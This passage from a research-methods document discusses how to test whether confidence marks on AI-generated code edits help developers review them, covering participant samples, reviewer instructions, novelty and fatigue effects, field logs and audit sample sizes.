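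### Participants and conditions unlike real work

Students are easier to recruit than developers, but they may respond differently. In the patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, the preference for supposedly human work came from the students, whose gap was 12.7 points. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases whichever source they were told the patch had. With so few decisions, the margin of error is at least 13 points either way, so the professionals could have had the same preference as the students. A tool for professionals needs a test with enough professionals to detect a gap of that size.

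Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance often used crowd workers and that about a third simulated the AI. Simulation is a sensible way to study a display that doesn't exist yet, but it can't show whether the team's own confidence values are good enough to help.

Reviewers' instructions can affect how many errors they catch more than any display does. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed code with two security holes. Of those given no special instructions, 3% found an error message that leaked private data and 21% found an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of those told that the researchers were interested in security, 46% and 61% did. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further.

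Telling participants to look for planted bugs gives them all a reason to doubt the edits, which is much of what a confidence mark is meant to do. The display may then appear useless even if it would help in ordinary work. It is better to ask for a normal review and explain the study's purpose afterwards. Keeping wrong edits to four in 20 also helps, because people who keep finding errors will soon start looking for them.

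A short test can overstate how much a display helps, because a new kind of mark attracts attention that may fade after a few weeks. Comparing results on the first five edits with the last five gives an early sign of fading, but tiredness can also make later results worse. The patch experiment took 68 minutes on average, and Iannone and colleagues acknowledge that later answers may have been less focused. Showing each person the edits in a different random order keeps tiredness from always affecting the same ones. A second session a month later would be a better check on whether the novelty effect fades.

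### What field logs can add

After release, logs can show whether developers still respond to the marks after getting used to them. Useful records include whether people run a test after seeing a mark, how often they change marked lines before accepting them, and how many people turn the display off. But logs rarely include people's reasons for these actions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes this limit in conversations with AI systems, where the record shows what users say next but little about their beliefs or later decisions.

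Developers who choose to turn on a display may be more careful than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The team can avoid this by releasing the display to a random half of developers and giving it to the rest a few months later. Developers who review each other's work should get it at the same time, because a mark that one person sees can affect what a colleague checks.

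If marks lead people to test code more thoroughly, they will find more faults, so counting later bug reports could make it look as if the display had made the code worse. The team should take a random sample of edits from each half and put them all through the same strong tests and expert review. If 10% of accepted edits are wrong without the display, detecting a fall to 7% takes about 1,350 audited edits from each half, and more if many come from the same developers. The sample should also include rejected edits, so the tool has to save them. Otherwise the team can't tell whether developers have become better at finding faults or are just accepting fewer edits.
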